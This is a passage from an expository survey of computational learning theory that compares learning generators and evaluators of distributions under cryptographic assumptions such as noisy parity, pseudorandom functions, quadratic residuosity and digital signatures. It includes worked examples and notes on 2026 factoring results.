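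Learning with errors, a close relative of noisy parity, replaces arithmetic modulo 2 with arithmetic modulo a larger number. Much of the cryptography designed to resist quantum computers relies on versions of it with extra algebraic structure. In November 2026 an AI at Anthropic discovered a quantum algorithm that solves two of these structured versions in quasi-polynomial time, as the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) reported in *Now It Can Be Told*. The algorithm's constants make it impractical even on a large quantum computer. The form of noisy parity that Theorem 16 needs has uniformly random coefficients and none of this structure.

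The main evidence for the assumption is that decades of attempts to refute it have failed. A proof that random instances are as hard to solve as the worst instances of some decoding problem would be stronger support. *Hardness Amplification for (Sparse) LPN* reviews such proofs. The first starts from codes with an error rate of only about (log n)/n and covers noisy parity only at noise rates very close to 1/2, where the labels carry almost no information. A later proof covers constant noise rates but needs a stronger assumption about decoding.

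### Why the argument does not cover generators

The proof of Theorem 16 relies on the probabilities of two strings that begin with a particular x. A generator doesn't let the learner choose x, so running it only produces more noisy examples of the parity, which the learner already had. The 1994 paper therefore leaves open whether these automata are learnable with a generator.

For large n, making new draws by adding stored ones is hardly better than sampling from the uniform distribution, because adding draws increases the noise. The sum of two draws is a valid example for a new x, but its noise rate is 0.18 instead of 0.1. To reach all 2^(n-1) values of x from a store of polynomial size, the generator would have to add roughly n/log n draws at a time, which would make the last bit almost a fair coin.

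Xiao shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some classes of functions are hard to PAC learn even on uniformly random inputs but easy in the corresponding sampling problem. Pirnay, Sweke and colleagues (2022), in *A super-polynomial quantum-classical separation for density modelling*, likewise report that when a function with one output bit is hard to predict, the distribution of inputs and labels is not necessarily hard to generate. Neither result settles whether generating is hard for noisy parity.

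### Pseudorandom functions

To prove that learning a generator can be hard, Kearns and colleagues replaced the single noisy bit with n bits from a pseudorandom function. A secret key k selects this function, f_k, from a large family. The function is easy to compute with the key, but without it no efficient algorithm can distinguish f_k from a completely random function, even if it can obtain f_k(x) for inputs of its choice.

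Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali showed in the 1980s how to build such a family. They start with a function that stretches n random bits into 2n bits that look random to every efficient algorithm. Applying it to the key gives a left half and a right half of n bits each. The first bit of x selects one half, the function stretches that half into 2n bits, the second bit of x selects one half of the result, and so on. The half selected after n steps is f_k(x). The possible selections form a tree with 2^n leaves, but computing the value at any one leaf takes only n steps. Later work showed how to make the stretching function from any one-way function, so pseudorandom functions exist if one-way functions do.

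The target distribution D_k consists of strings of 2n bits. The first n bits are a uniformly random x, and the last n are f_k(x). Given the key k, it is easy to write both a generator and an evaluator. The generator picks x and computes f_k(x), and the evaluator returns 2^-n if the second half of the string is f_k of the first half and 0 otherwise. By Theorem 17, if one-way functions exist, no efficient learner can find a good generator or a good evaluator from samples.

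The proof for generators shows that a generator with a small KL divergence must produce correct values of f_k that the learner has never seen. Suppose n = 100 and the generator's distribution Q has a KL divergence of at most 1 bit from D_k. Each correct pair (x, f_k(x)) has probability 2^-100 under D_k. If Q gave less than 2^-103 to more than 99% of the correct pairs, the log ratio of D_k to Q would exceed 3 bits on each of them. The other pairs could lower the average log ratio by at most 0.07 bits, because their total probability under Q is at most 1. The KL divergence, which is this average, would therefore be at least 2.9 bits. So Q must give at least 2^-103 to at least 1% of the correct pairs, and the generator produces a correct pair at least once in 800 runs on average.

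Nearly all of those pairs are new, since the 1% comprises more than 10^28 pairs and the learner may have seen only a million draws. But a random guess at a 100-bit value succeeds with probability 2^-100, so a success rate of one in 800 would distinguish f_k from a truly random function. A tester could run the learner on pairs from the unknown function, run the resulting generator, and check whether it gives the right value at a new x. If the function were truly random, the generator would essentially never give the right value.

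For general n and a KL divergence of at most d bits, Kearns and colleagues find that the generator produces a new correct pair with probability at least 1/(5n·2^d). If d grows no faster than a multiple of log n, this contradicts the security of f_k, so no efficient learner can get that close to D_k. The uniform distribution on 2n-bit strings has a KL divergence of exactly n bits from D_k. In the noisy parity problem, the learner only had to remove the last half-bit of divergence.

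An evaluator with a small KL divergence breaks the function more directly. It assigns (x, f_k(x)) a probability of at least 2^-103 for at least 1% of x's, whereas a random 200-bit string gets 2^-200 on average. A probability that high therefore almost certainly means that the second half of the string is f_k(x).

This test needs f_k only at random inputs, which the draws supply. The test for a generator needs the correct value at whatever x the generator happens to produce, so the tester has to be able to query the function. That difference matters for the cryptographic assumption. A weak pseudorandom function has to look random only to an algorithm that sees its values at random inputs, and Pirnay and colleagues prove that any such function makes evaluators hard to learn. In 2022 they listed the same question for generators as open. Their overview of the pairs (x, f(x)) shows how much more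 is known about evaluators:

| The function f | Learning an evaluator | Learning a generator |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudorandom, even against chosen queries | Hard | Hard |
| Pseudorandom at random inputs only | Hard | Open |
| Hard to PAC learn, one output bit | Hard | Not necessarily hard |
| Hard to PAC learn, at most about log n output bits | Hard | Open |
| Hard to PAC learn, more output bits | Open | Open |

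The limit of about log n output bits arises because the learner compares every possible completion of x. There are two completions with one output bit and n with log2 n bits, which is still feasible, but n bits would give 2^n completions, too many to compare.

### A wrong generator that passes every efficient test

A learner for D_k could output the uniform distribution on 2n-bit strings. Almost every string it produced would be wrong, since a random second half equals f_k(x) with probability only 2^-n. The total variation distance from the target is 1 - 2^-n, close to the maximum of 1, and the KL divergence is n bits. Risteski and Vuong nevertheless point out that no efficient discriminator algorithm can reliably tell this generator's strings from the target's.

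Because f_k is pseudorandom, no efficient discriminator can distinguish pairs (x, f_k(x)) from pairs of random strings. The learner's failure under the 1994 definition therefore can't be detected from draws alone in limited computing time, though anyone with the key can detect it immediately by computing f_k(x) and comparing it with the second string in each pair.

Whether this is a weakness of the theorem depends on how the copy is used. The uniform generator works as well as the true one if its only users are efficient algorithms without the key, but it is useless to a recipient who checks each string with the key. Risteski and Vuong set out to avoid this ambiguity. They base their hard distributions on digital signatures and give an efficient discriminator that can tell any efficient learner's output from true samples.

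### What becomes learnable without one-way functions

One-way functions are enough to make both tasks hard for general circuits. They also determine whether inductive inference is possible, which is the problem of watching an efficiently generated sequence and predicting its next element. Russell Impagliazzo and Leonid Levin proved in 1990 that this can be done, on average over the sequences, if and only if one-way functions do not exist (cited in Binnendyk, Carmosino and colleagues, 2021, *Learning with distributional inverters*).

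A series of draws from D_k, with k chosen at random, is such a sequence. An ideal forecaster would weigh every key by how well it explains the draws so far. The draws can provide at most n bits of information about the key, so over m draws the forecaster's KL divergence from the target averages at most n/m bits per draw. With a 100-bit key and 1,000 draws, that is 0.1 bits. The draws therefore provide enough information to learn the target, but weighing 2^n keys takes too much computation. If one-way functions did not exist, an efficient algorithm could approximate the ideal forecast and continue the series with new draws. This guarantee would hold only on average over targets that a known efficient process picks at random, whereas the 1994 definition requires success on every member of the class.

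Xiao works in the opposite direction and assumes an algorithm that learns generators for all small circuits. By the argument of Theorem 17, this algorithm would break every candidate pseudorandom function, including those defined by a separate circuit for each input length. This would give a way to invert every small circuit. Given an output, the inverter would pick an input almost uniformly at random from all those that yield it.

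A learner can predict labels by combining the generator with the inverter. In the simplest case, it treats labelled examples (x, y) as draws and obtains a generator for them. To predict the label of a given x, it uses the inverter to find random bits that make the generator output x, then runs the generator on those bits and reads off y. Applied to noisy parity, this method would recover the hidden parity from a generator, whereas Theorem 16 needed an evaluator. Xiao's full proof also covers examples that follow no fixed rule, where the learner has to do almost as well as the best small circuit.

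Xiao notes that if inverting circuits is hard, then PAC learning is hard, but that the converse is not known to hold. An efficient inverter for all circuits therefore might not make learning easy in the worst case.

Binnendyk and colleagues use inverters to learn functions rather than distributions, so their theorem gives neither a generator nor an evaluator. Suppose a sampler S turns random bits r into inputs x. Their method learns the function f(S(r)) on uniformly random r, then predicts f(x) by inverting S at x. They show that if an efficient algorithm could distinguish the full table of a random function from that of a function with small circuits, every function with polynomial-size circuits would be learnable on any efficiently sampled inputs. Such an algorithm would also break one-way functions. Their learner may query f at inputs of its choice, which a learner with only draws cannot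 do.

### Learners with quantum computers

How hard D_k is to learn depends on the learner's computer. If f_k is secure against ordinary computers but not quantum ones, a quantum learner might succeed on the same draws. Distinguishing f_k from a random function would not be enough, since the learner has to produce a program from random examples alone. Sweke and colleagues therefore looked for a pseudorandom function whose key a quantum computer can recover from such examples.

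They built one by modifying the tree construction of Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali. Its security depends on the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption for a group where powers of an element g are easy to compute. Under this assumption, no efficient classical algorithm given g^a and g^b can tell g^(ab) from a random power of g. A quantum computer can tell them apart because it can efficiently compute discrete logarithms, which lets it recover a from g^a. The quantum learner uses the same ability to find the key.

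The 2020 result concerns only generators. Under the Diffie–Hellman assumption, no efficient classical algorithm learns a generator for this class, but an efficient quantum algorithm does. Both learners receive classical samples, and the target distributions come from classical circuits. The algorithm for discrete logarithms needs a fault-tolerant quantum computer, so Sweke and colleagues do not expect anyone to demonstrate the advantage on small, noisy machines.

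Two years later, Pirnay and colleagues extended the separation to evaluators for the same class of distributions. Classical hardness followed from their theorem on weak pseudorandom functions, since every pseudorandom function is also a weak one. The earlier quantum learner needed only a simple modification, because a learner that has recovered the key can output either a generator or an evaluator.

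## The hidden coin: a sampler that stores its data

A generator that replays stored draws is usually poor, but Kearns and colleagues constructed a class of distributions for which adding one multiplication makes it good. The class also completes the separation between learning to generate and learning to evaluate, which OR circuits established only in part. Under a cryptographic assumption, an efficient learner can find a good generator for every distribution in the class but cannot always find even an approximate evaluator.

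### Squares modulo a product of two primes

Arithmetic modulo N keeps only the remainder after division by N. Let N be 21, the product of the primes 3 and 7. Twelve of the numbers below 21 share no factor with it: 1, 2, 4, 5, 8, 10, 11, 13, 16, 17, 19 and 20. Squaring them modulo 21 gives only 1, 4 and 16, and each of these has four square roots. For example, 2, 5, 16 and 19 all square to 4. The other nine are non-squares. Whenever N is the product of two different odd primes p and q, a quarter of the numbers below N that share no factor with it are squares.

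Anyone who knows p and q can recognise the squares quickly. A number y is a square modulo N exactly when it is a square modulo both primes. It is a square modulo p exactly when y^((p-1)/2) leaves remainder 1 when divided by p. For y = 5 and p = 7, 5^3 = 125 leaves remainder 6, so 5 is not a square modulo 7.

Without the primes, we can only partly test whether y is a square modulo N, using its Jacobi symbol. The symbol is 1 if y is a square modulo both primes or modulo neither, and -1 if it is a square modulo exactly one of them. A procedure much like Euclid's algorithm computes it from y and N alone. For N = 21, the symbol is -1 for 2, 8, 10, 11, 13 and 19, so these are non-squares, but it is 1 for both the squares 1, 4 and 16 and the non-squares 5, 17 and 20. The quadratic residuosity assumption is that, for large random primes, no efficient algorithm can separate squares from non-squares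 in the half with symbol 1 noticeably better than by guessing.

### A coin toss inside a number

Two primes of n/4 bits each, a probability r and a non-square z define a hidden-coin distribution. N is the product of the two primes. Each draw starts with a random x that shares no factor with N. With probability r, the output y is the square x^2 modulo N, and otherwise it is the non-square z·x^2 modulo N. The draw is the n-bit string (y, N).

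With N = 21, z = 5 and r = 3/4, the numbers 1, 4 and 16 each have probability 1/4, and 5, 17 and 20 each have probability 1/12. Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali had used the same method to hide single bits in a 1982 encryption scheme.

The 1994 definition lets z be any non-square, including one with Jacobi symbol -1. In that case anyone can work out the coin's value from the symbol. This does not affect the hardness result, because a learner must succeed on every member of the class, including those where z has Jacobi symbol 1.

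The learner of Theorem 18 stores its whole sample. To produce a new draw, it picks one of the stored numbers at random and multiplies it by a fresh random square, keeping the remainder after division by N. For N = 21, the random square is 1, 4 or 16, so a stored 5 becomes 5, 20 or 17 (5 × 16 is 80, which leaves remainder 17), and a stored 4 becomes 4, 16 or 1. Multiplying by a square doesn't change whether a number is a square, so the new draw has the same hidden coin toss as the stored number. If N has 2,048 bits, each stored number can turn into any of about 2^2046 numbers, all equally likely.

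The generator therefore outputs a square with probability exactly equal to the share of squares in the store. With 10,000 stored draws, this share is within 0.01 of r about 95% of the time. If r is 0.5 and the share is 0.51, the KL divergence is only about 0.0003 bits.

The published sketch of the proof omits the case in which every stored draw is a square. If r is 0.999, this happens nine times in ten with a store of 100 draws. The generator then never outputs a non-square, and its KL divergence is infinite. The learner can avoid this by having the generator, in a small fraction of runs, output a random number that shares no factor with N.

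The learner reproduces the bias but cannot determine what it is. Under the quadratic residuosity assumption, when z has Jacobi symbol 1, no efficient algorithm can tell from the draws whether r is 0.9, 0.1 or 0.5 (a fair coin). A generator could therefore ignore the sample and output random numbers with Jacobi symbol 1, and no efficient observer without p and q could tell its output from the learner's. For r = 0.9, the generator's KL divergence from the target would be 0.531 bits, the same as in the noisy parity problem, and for any r it would be at most 1 bit. The learner needs to store its data only to close this gap. The 1994 definition requires closing it, and an observer who knows p and q can detect it.

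### What an evaluator would reveal

Kearns and colleagues leave out the proof that evaluators are hard to learn, calling it straightforward. One version of the proof uses the member of the class with r = 1, whose draws are all squares. Anyone can simulate these draws by squaring random numbers, without knowing p and q.

Suppose a tester feeds such draws to a learner and gets an evaluator with a KL divergence of at most 0.01 bits from the target. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is then at most 0.059, so the evaluator assigns all the non-squares together a probability of at most 0.059. The target assigns each square a probability of about 4/N. The tester calls a number a square if the evaluator returns more than 2/N. This rule is wrong for at most 12% of the squares and at most 12% of the non-squares with Jacobi symbol 1, which is far better than guessing.

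The tester can even decide whether one particular y is a square. Multiplying y by several random squares gives random numbers that are squares exactly when y is, and the tester's majority answer on them is almost always right. So the trick that makes the generator easy to learn also turns a rough evaluator into a reliable test for squares, which contradicts the assumption.

Every member of the class nevertheless has a small evaluator. Given p, q, r and z, a short program checks whether y is a square or z times a square, and returns 4r/((p-1)(q-1)) in the first case and 4(1-r)/((p-1)(q-1)) in the second. For N = 21 and r = 3/4, these values are the 1/4 and 1/12 found above. Anyone who knows the primes can write this evaluator down, but an efficient learner cannot find it from draws. With OR circuits, by contrast, a small exact evaluator probably does not exist.

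### Why the trick fails for noisy parity

Each draw from noisy parity also hides a biased coin, which determines whether the last bit is correct. Adding stored draws together re-randomises them but makes errors more likely. If the last bit of a single draw is wrong with probability eta, the last bit of the sum of k draws is wrong with probability (1 - (1 - 2·eta)^k)/2.

The sums must also cover all the possible strings. With n = 1,000, eta = 0.1 and a million stored draws, the first 999 bits can take 2^999 values. There are about 2^993 ways to choose 65 of the stored draws and about 2^1007 ways to choose 66, so the generator would have to add about 66 at a time. The error rate would then be only 2 × 10^-7 below one half.

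The hidden coin avoids this because anyone can make fresh squares, and multiplying by one changes the number but not the result of the toss. If the learner multiplied stored draws by one another, the bias would fade as it does for parity. With r = 0.9, the product of two draws would be a square 82% of the time. For noisy parity, the counterpart of a fresh square would be a new example with a label known to be correct, and Gaussian elimination on enough of those examples would reveal the secret parity.

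### How large the generator must be

The hidden-coin generator contains its training data, so it grows as the required error, epsilon, shrinks. In the 1994 proof, the generator stores on the order of 1/epsilon^2 draws. Reducing epsilon from 1/100 to 1/10,000 raises that number from about ten thousand to about a hundred million.

A far shorter generator exists. It needs only N, one non-square of the right kind and an estimate of r whose number of digits grows as log(1/epsilon). The store very probably contains such a non-square, and counting the stored squares would give the estimate, but the learner cannot tell the squares from the non-squares. Conjecture 19 of the 1994 paper is that, under the quadratic residuosity assumption, the size of any efficient learner's generator must grow at least as fast as 1/epsilon^alpha for some constant alpha above 0.

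This cannot happen in classification, where the learner predicts yes-or-no labels. An algorithm that always finds a short explanation of a large enough sample is a learning algorithm, a principle known as Occam's razor. The converse also holds in Valiant's PAC model if the learner must work for every distribution of inputs. Whenever a class of small circuits is efficiently learnable, some efficient learner outputs a hypothesis whose size grows only as log(1/epsilon), even though the number of examples it needs may grow as 1/epsilon.

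The converse comes from boosting, which trains a series of rough rules, each mainly on the examples that earlier rules got wrong, and combines them by a vote. The error falls exponentially with the number of rules, so about log(1/epsilon) rules are enough to reach error epsilon. Xiao notes that no equivalent technique is known for learning to sample. One obstacle is that a boosting algorithm can check its rules against the labels, whereas the learner in the hidden coin example cannot tell whether its generator outputs too many squares.

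Kearns and colleagues stress that the difficulty is purely computational, because a learner with unlimited time would factor N, count the squares and write the short generator. They also note that standard statistical methods, such as nearest-neighbour and kernel estimates, keep the whole sample, although this does not prove they must.

Naor showed in 1996 that some distributions can be learned to within any epsilon, but only with a hypothesis whose size is proportional to 1/epsilon. (The abstract has "epsilon" instead of "1/epsilon", which would make more accurate hypotheses smaller.) The result covers both generators and evaluators. Since evaluators for the hidden coin are hard to learn at any size, the result must concern other distributions. It establishes the phenomenon that Kearns and colleagues were looking for but does not settle their conjecture about the hidden coin.

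### If factoring becomes easy

A learner that could factor N could test whether each stored number is a square, estimate r from the count and pick out a non-square. It could then write both a short generator and a short evaluator, so Theorem 18 would no longer separate the two tasks and Conjecture 19 would no longer apply. The assumption that squares are hard to recognise could also fail even if factoring is hard, since nobody has proved that recognising squares is as hard as factoring.

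Quantum computers can do this in principle. In 1994, Peter Shor introduced polynomial-time quantum algorithms for factoring and discrete logarithms (Gidney and Ekerå, 2021, *Breaking RSA Using Shor's Algorithm*). The hidden coin therefore separates generators from evaluators only for classical learners. The largest number factored by running Shor's algorithm on quantum hardware is 21, according to *Is RSA broken?*, a website that tracks attacks on RSA encryption. The site cites a 2025 estimate by Gidney that a machine with fewer than a million noisy qubits could factor a 2,048-bit number.

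The argument of Theorem 18 uses only two properties of squares: anyone can re-randomise a hidden bit, and nobody without the key can read it. Another encryption scheme with both properties would give the same separation even if factoring became easy.

### Factoring in 2026

RSA keys, like the hidden coin, depend on a public product N of two secret primes, so attacks on RSA show how large N has to be. Two public factoring records fell within 16 days in September 2026, according to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026). *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the factors of the larger number, which has 896 bits. According to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026), Weis used Anthropic's model Claude to adapt existing factoring software to graphics processors, and the run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. Two months later, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit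 RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that AI agents working with cryptographers had found ways to forge signatures and factor keys at 1,024 bits that need fewer resources. Keys of 2,048 bits or more remained secure.

These results make hidden coins with a small N readable. But the quadratic residuosity assumption concerns how the time needed for an attack grows with the length of N. The best practical method, the general number field sieve, takes about exp(1.92 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3)) steps, which grows faster than any polynomial in the number of bits. By this formula, a 2,048-bit number takes about 3.5 × 10^10 times as long to factor as an 896-bit one, or roughly a trillion GPU-years at the speed of the September record. If the time grew as the cube of the length, it would take only 12 times as long. In January 2026, *Deterministic methods for finding elements of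 large multiplicative order* stated that no polynomial-time factoring algorithm was known, even among methods that use randomness or unproved assumptions.

Several theorems from autumn 2026 concern growth rates, but none reaches polynomial time. *Deterministic Factoring in Time N^o(1)* (Rousseau, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that a deterministic algorithm can factor in N^(o(1)) steps. The best earlier bound was about N^(1/5). The proof builds on the counting method that refuted the exponential-time hypothesis.

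*谷歌研究院发布6篇由AI完成的数学论文，包含数论、博弈论、图论* (Yang Liang, 2026), a report for the Chinese news site DoNews, describes two more results that Google's AI system Cogentic produced in November. One is a randomised algorithm with a proved running time of the same form as that of the number field sieve, whose running time had rested on unproved assumptions. The new bound has a constant of 105 where the sieve's has 1.92, so for a 2,048-bit number it is far worse than the bound for trying every possible divisor. The other result is an algorithm that uses no randomness and provably takes subexponential time.

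On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not say which algorithms were involved, so it is not publicly known whether the weaknesses affect factoring or the recognition of squares.

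## Digital signatures: easy to evaluate, hard to sample

With the hidden coin, a learner can produce new draws but cannot compute their probabilities. In 1996, Naor used the idea behind digital signatures to construct a class of distributions for which the reverse is true.

### Signing and verifying

A signature scheme consists of three efficient algorithms. Key generation turns a random seed into a secret key and a matching public key. Signing uses the secret key to compute a message's signature. Verification takes a message, a signature and the public key, and accepts or rejects.

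In a toy version of the RSA scheme, the public key is the number N = 33 with the exponent 3, and the secret key is the exponent 7. The signature of the message 2 is 29, the remainder when 2^7 = 128 is divided by 33. Anyone can verify the signature by cubing 29, dividing by 33, and checking that the remainder is 2. Finding the secret exponent requires the factors of N, which are hard to find when N is large, so only the person who chose the primes can sign a given message.

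A flaw in this toy version lets anyone generate signed messages without the secret key. They can pick a signature first, say 5, and cube it to get the message it belongs to, 26. Random signatures give uniformly random messages, so this shortcut is a perfect generator. Practical versions prevent this by hashing the message before signing it. Cubing a random number then gives only a hash, and nobody knows an efficient way to find a message with that hash.

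The definition of security has to exclude such shortcuts. A forger receives the public key and many random messages with their signatures, and wins by producing a valid signature on any other message. A scheme is secure against random message attacks if winning is infeasible in the same sense as inverting a one-way function. The usual definition lets the forger choose which messages to have signed. Such a forger could choose them at random, so any scheme that meets the usual definition also meets this one.

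In a unique signature scheme, each message has exactly one valid signature under each genuine public key. The toy scheme and the version with a hash function both have this property. Cryptographers have built secure unique signature schemes under several number-theoretic assumptions.

### An evaluator from a single draw

Suppose messages are 128 bits long and signatures are 2,048. Each key pair defines a distribution, and each draw from it consists of the public key, a uniformly random message and that message's signature.

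The evaluator checks that a string begins with the right public key and that its signature is valid, and returns 2^-128 if both are true and 0 otherwise. A learner can write this evaluator after a single draw, since the draw contains the public key, and its KL divergence from the target is zero. The probabilities add up to 1 because each of the 2^128 messages has one valid signature. If each message had a thousand valid signatures, the values would add up to a thousand, and correcting them would require knowing how often the signer uses each signature.

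The evaluator barely helps with sampling. Rejection sampling would need about 2^2048 proposals, because a random string is almost never the right signature.

### Turning a learner into a forger

If an efficient learner could find a good generator, a forger could use it as follows:

1. The forger receives the public key and a million random messages with their signatures.
2. It puts the public key in front of each pair, which gives a million draws from the target distribution.
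3. It runs the learner on these draws and obtains a generator.
4. It runs the generator once and submits the resulting message and signature.

Kalavasis, Li and Zampetakis (2026), in *PAC Learning to Sample*, calculate the forger's chances when the learner has at least a 2/3 chance of producing a generator within total variation distance 1/4 of the target distribution. A draw from the target distribution contains one of the million known messages with probability at most 10^6/2^128, or about 3 × 10^-33, and is otherwise a valid pair with a new message. A generator within 1/4 of the target must therefore output a valid pair with a new message with probability at least 3/4 minus that amount. Multiplying by the learner's 2/3 chance of success gives the forger a chance of about 1/2 or more, so the scheme is not secure.

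Even a generator at a distance of 0.99 from the target would break the scheme, because it would still forge a signature in about 1% of its runs. So if the scheme is secure, no efficient learner can reliably get that close. By Pinsker's inequality, none can reliably reach a small KL divergence either.

A generator that replays the million stored pairs outputs only valid signatures, but it never signs a new message, so it does not count as a forger. It also fails as a learner, because its total variation distance from the target is almost 1, as in the earlier example of replayed strings.

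This conclusion depends on measuring the distance for the particular sample the learner received. If a learner stores one draw and repeats it forever, its output follows the target distribution exactly when averaged over all the samples it might have received. Kalavasis and colleagues therefore define the distance with the training sample held fixed, so memorising does not help.

Anyone can detect a wrong generator by verifying its signatures, which was not true of the pseudorandom pairs in the 1994 paper. This is why Risteski and Vuong embed signatures in their physical models.

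### Sets that no small program can sample

Every distribution in the signature class has a small generator, a circuit that contains the secret key, but it is hard for the learner to find. *Samplability Makes Learning Easier* studies what it calls explicit evasive sets, which have no small generator even though a small circuit can check whether a string belongs to the set. A small circuit can always store a few members of such a set and output them at random, but by definition no small circuit can do much better.

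Explicit evasive sets are conjectured to exist, and proving that they do would also prove that P does not equal NP. The evidence for the conjecture is a proof that such sets exist if all programs can consult a shared, completely random function.

Even when small generators exist, no single class can show which task is harder in general. Xiao points out that the hidden coin and Naor's class give conflicting evidence, and instead compares the learning problems on the class of all circuits of a given size. Both tasks are infeasible for that class if one-way functions exist.

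### Learning from the solutions of a formula

The signature distribution is uniform over the strings that pass a test. *Inverse problems in approximate uniform generation* (De, Diakonikolas and Servedio, 2012) studies such distributions for many kinds of test. Each test is a Boolean formula, and the learner knows the class the formula comes from but not the formula itself. The learner receives uniformly random satisfying assignments (settings of the variables that make the formula true) and must output a generator whose distribution is within total variation distance epsilon of the uniform distribution over all satisfying assignments.

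This task is harder than learning to classify strings as satisfying or not. Suppose a formula with 100 variables has 2^50 satisfying assignments. A classifier that always answers no is wrong on only one string in 2^50, but it gives no information about which strings satisfy the formula. A generator has to be accurate relative to the satisfying set, however small that set is.

#### Carrying hardness to 3-CNF formulas

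A 3-CNF formula joins clauses with "and", and each clause joins up to three variables or negated variables with "or". De and colleagues show that learning to sample from the solutions of such formulas is hard if suitable signature schemes exist. If the signatures resist subexponential-time attacks, no subexponential-time learner exists.

For a fixed public key, verification is a Boolean circuit that takes a message and a signature and outputs 1 if they match. To translate the circuit into a 3-CNF formula, one adds a variable for each gate's output and clauses that force this variable to have the right value. For an AND gate with inputs a and b and output c, the clauses are (not c or a), (not c or b) and (c or not a or not b). A final clause requires the circuit to output 1. Each valid pair determines the value of every gate, so it gives exactly one satisfying assignment. With 128-bit messages,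 the formula has exactly 2^128 satisfying assignments.

The translation must preserve the number of solutions so that the draws stay uniform. If one signed message corresponded to a single satisfying assignment and another to a million, random signed messages would not give uniformly random assignments. The forger must also translate in both directions. It runs the circuit on each signed message to fill in the gate values and gives the resulting assignments to the learner. It then takes an assignment from the learner's generator and deletes the gate values, which leaves a forged signature.

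A learner can recover a 3-CNF formula almost perfectly and still be unable to sample from it. With OR circuits, recovering the circuit immediately gave a generator. To learn a 3-CNF formula, a simple algorithm starts with every possible clause and deletes each one that some draw violates. With 1,000 variables, there are about 1.3 billion three-variable clauses to check, which is feasible. With enough draws, the remaining clauses form a formula whose solutions include nearly all of the target's and no others.

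#### Two halfspaces

A halfspace is the set of strings for which a weighted sum of the bits reaches some threshold. Two halfspaces together can express an equation, because a sum equals 44 exactly when it is at least 44 and at most 44. Such equations can encode 3-CNF formulas without changing the number of solutions.

One encoding turns the clause (a or b or c) into the equation a + b + c + u + 2v = 4, where u and v are new bits. If one, two or three of a, b and c are 1, then u + 2v must be 3, 2 or 1, and exactly one choice of u and v gives each value. If none is 1, the equation has no solution, since u + 2v is at most 3. A negated variable enters as 1 - a. The left side never exceeds 6, so the equation for a second clause can be multiplied by 10 and added to the first without carrying. The combined equation has 44 on the right and holds only if both original equations do. With more clauses,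 the numbers have more digits.

Intersections of two halfspaces are therefore as hard for the learner as 3-CNF formulas. De and colleagues extend the result to monotone 2-CNF formulas, which appeared in the proof about OR circuits. These formulas always have a solution, so a reduction from circuits that may have none cannot preserve the number of solutions exactly. De and colleagues instead adapt constructions from proofs that approximate counting is hard. These constructions make the solutions that encode valid signatures far outnumber the rest.

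### What an efficient learner can do

De and colleagues give an algorithm that learns to sample for a single halfspace in time polynomial in n and 1/epsilon. Their other main algorithm is for DNF formulas, which join terms with "or", each term being an "and" of variables or negated variables. It takes n^(O(log(s/epsilon))) steps for a formula with s terms, more than polynomial but far less than exponential.

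Both algorithms combine three components. The first, which is new, is a densifier. It uses the draws to find a larger set that contains nearly all the target's solutions and in which those solutions are not too rare. The second is a way to sample from this larger set and estimate its size. The third is a statistical-query learner, a classification algorithm that uses its examples only to estimate averages.

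The densifier for DNF formulas repeatedly takes a small group of draws and keeps the variables on which they all agree. With 1,000 variables, a group has about 20 draws. If half of all draws satisfy a particular term, then about one group in a million consists entirely of draws that satisfy it. The draws in such a group agree on every variable in the term, and the chance that they also agree on some other variable is only about 0.2%, so the variables kept are almost always exactly those in the term. A few million tries are enough to find this term, but a term satisfied by only 1% of draws would take about 10^40 tries. This is why the running time is more than polynomial. The densifier discards any candidate term that too many strings satisfy and joins the others with "or".

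Once the larger set is available, the learner has to separate the target's solutions from the rest of it. An ordinary classification algorithm would need labelled examples of both kinds, but the draws are all solutions. A statistical-query learner can do without labels. If q is any function of a string x and its label, and P is the share of solutions in the larger set, then

average of q(x, label of x) = average of q(x, no) + P × average over the draws of [q(x, yes) - q(x, no)].

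The first average on the right treats every member of the larger set as a non-solution, and the second term corrects for the solutions. For example, if solutions make up a tenth of the set and 70% of the draws start with 1, the learner can calculate that solutions starting with 1 make up 7% of the set. The resulting classifier is accurate on the right scale. The generator picks random members of the larger set until the classifier accepts one.

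P depends on how many solutions the target has, which is unknown, so the learner tries sizes from 1 to 2^n, each larger than the last by a factor of 1 + epsilon. With n = 100 and epsilon = 0.1, this takes about 730 guesses, each yielding a candidate generator. A tournament then compares the candidates in pairs and picks a good one. Each comparison requires approximate evaluators for both candidates, to determine which strings each one makes more likely and check this against the draws. This method of learning to sample therefore relies on evaluation, even though it outputs only a generator.

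### Known formulas and unknown formulas

De and colleagues find that sampling when the formula is known can be easy while learning from draws how to sample is hard, and vice versa. The hardness results in the table depend on cryptographic or similar assumptions.

| Target | Sampling from a known description | Learning to sample from draws |
|---|---|---|
| One halfspace | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
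| DNF formula with s terms | Polynomial time | n^(O(log(s/epsilon))) |
| 3-CNF formula, or two halfspaces | Hard | Hard |
| Messages with authentication codes | Easy | Hard |
| Symmetries of a graph | Hard | Easy |

A message authentication code works like a signature scheme, except that the same secret key both creates and checks the codes. The textbook chapter *Digital signatures* describes this difference as an asymmetry in the keys. For a message authentication code, the description of the target distribution is the secret key. Anyone who has it can pick a random message and compute its code, whereas a learner with only draws would have to forge one. Signatures could not give this result, because their description contains the public key but not the secret key needed to sign.

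A symmetry of a graph is a rearrangement of its points that keeps all the connections the same. Given only the graph, finding a random symmetry is at least as hard as deciding whether the graph has any symmetry besides the one that leaves every point in place. But applying two symmetries in a row also gives a symmetry, so a learner that has seen a few can combine them into new ones.

Suppose the graph has 100 points. Until the learner can make every symmetry by combining the ones it has drawn, it can make at most half of them, so the next draw has at least a 1/2 chance of being one it could not already make. Each such draw at least doubles the number of symmetries it can make. The graph has at most 100! symmetries, or about 2^525, so roughly a thousand draws are enough on average. Standard algorithms can then combine the draws to produce uniformly random symmetries, without the learner ever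 needing to reconstruct the graph.

De and colleagues assume here that deciding whether two graphs have the same structure is hard. In 2015, László Babai announced an algorithm that solves this problem in only slightly more than polynomial time, so the gap between the two tasks is now known to be much smaller for graphs than for authentication codes.

### Learning to sample without an online learner

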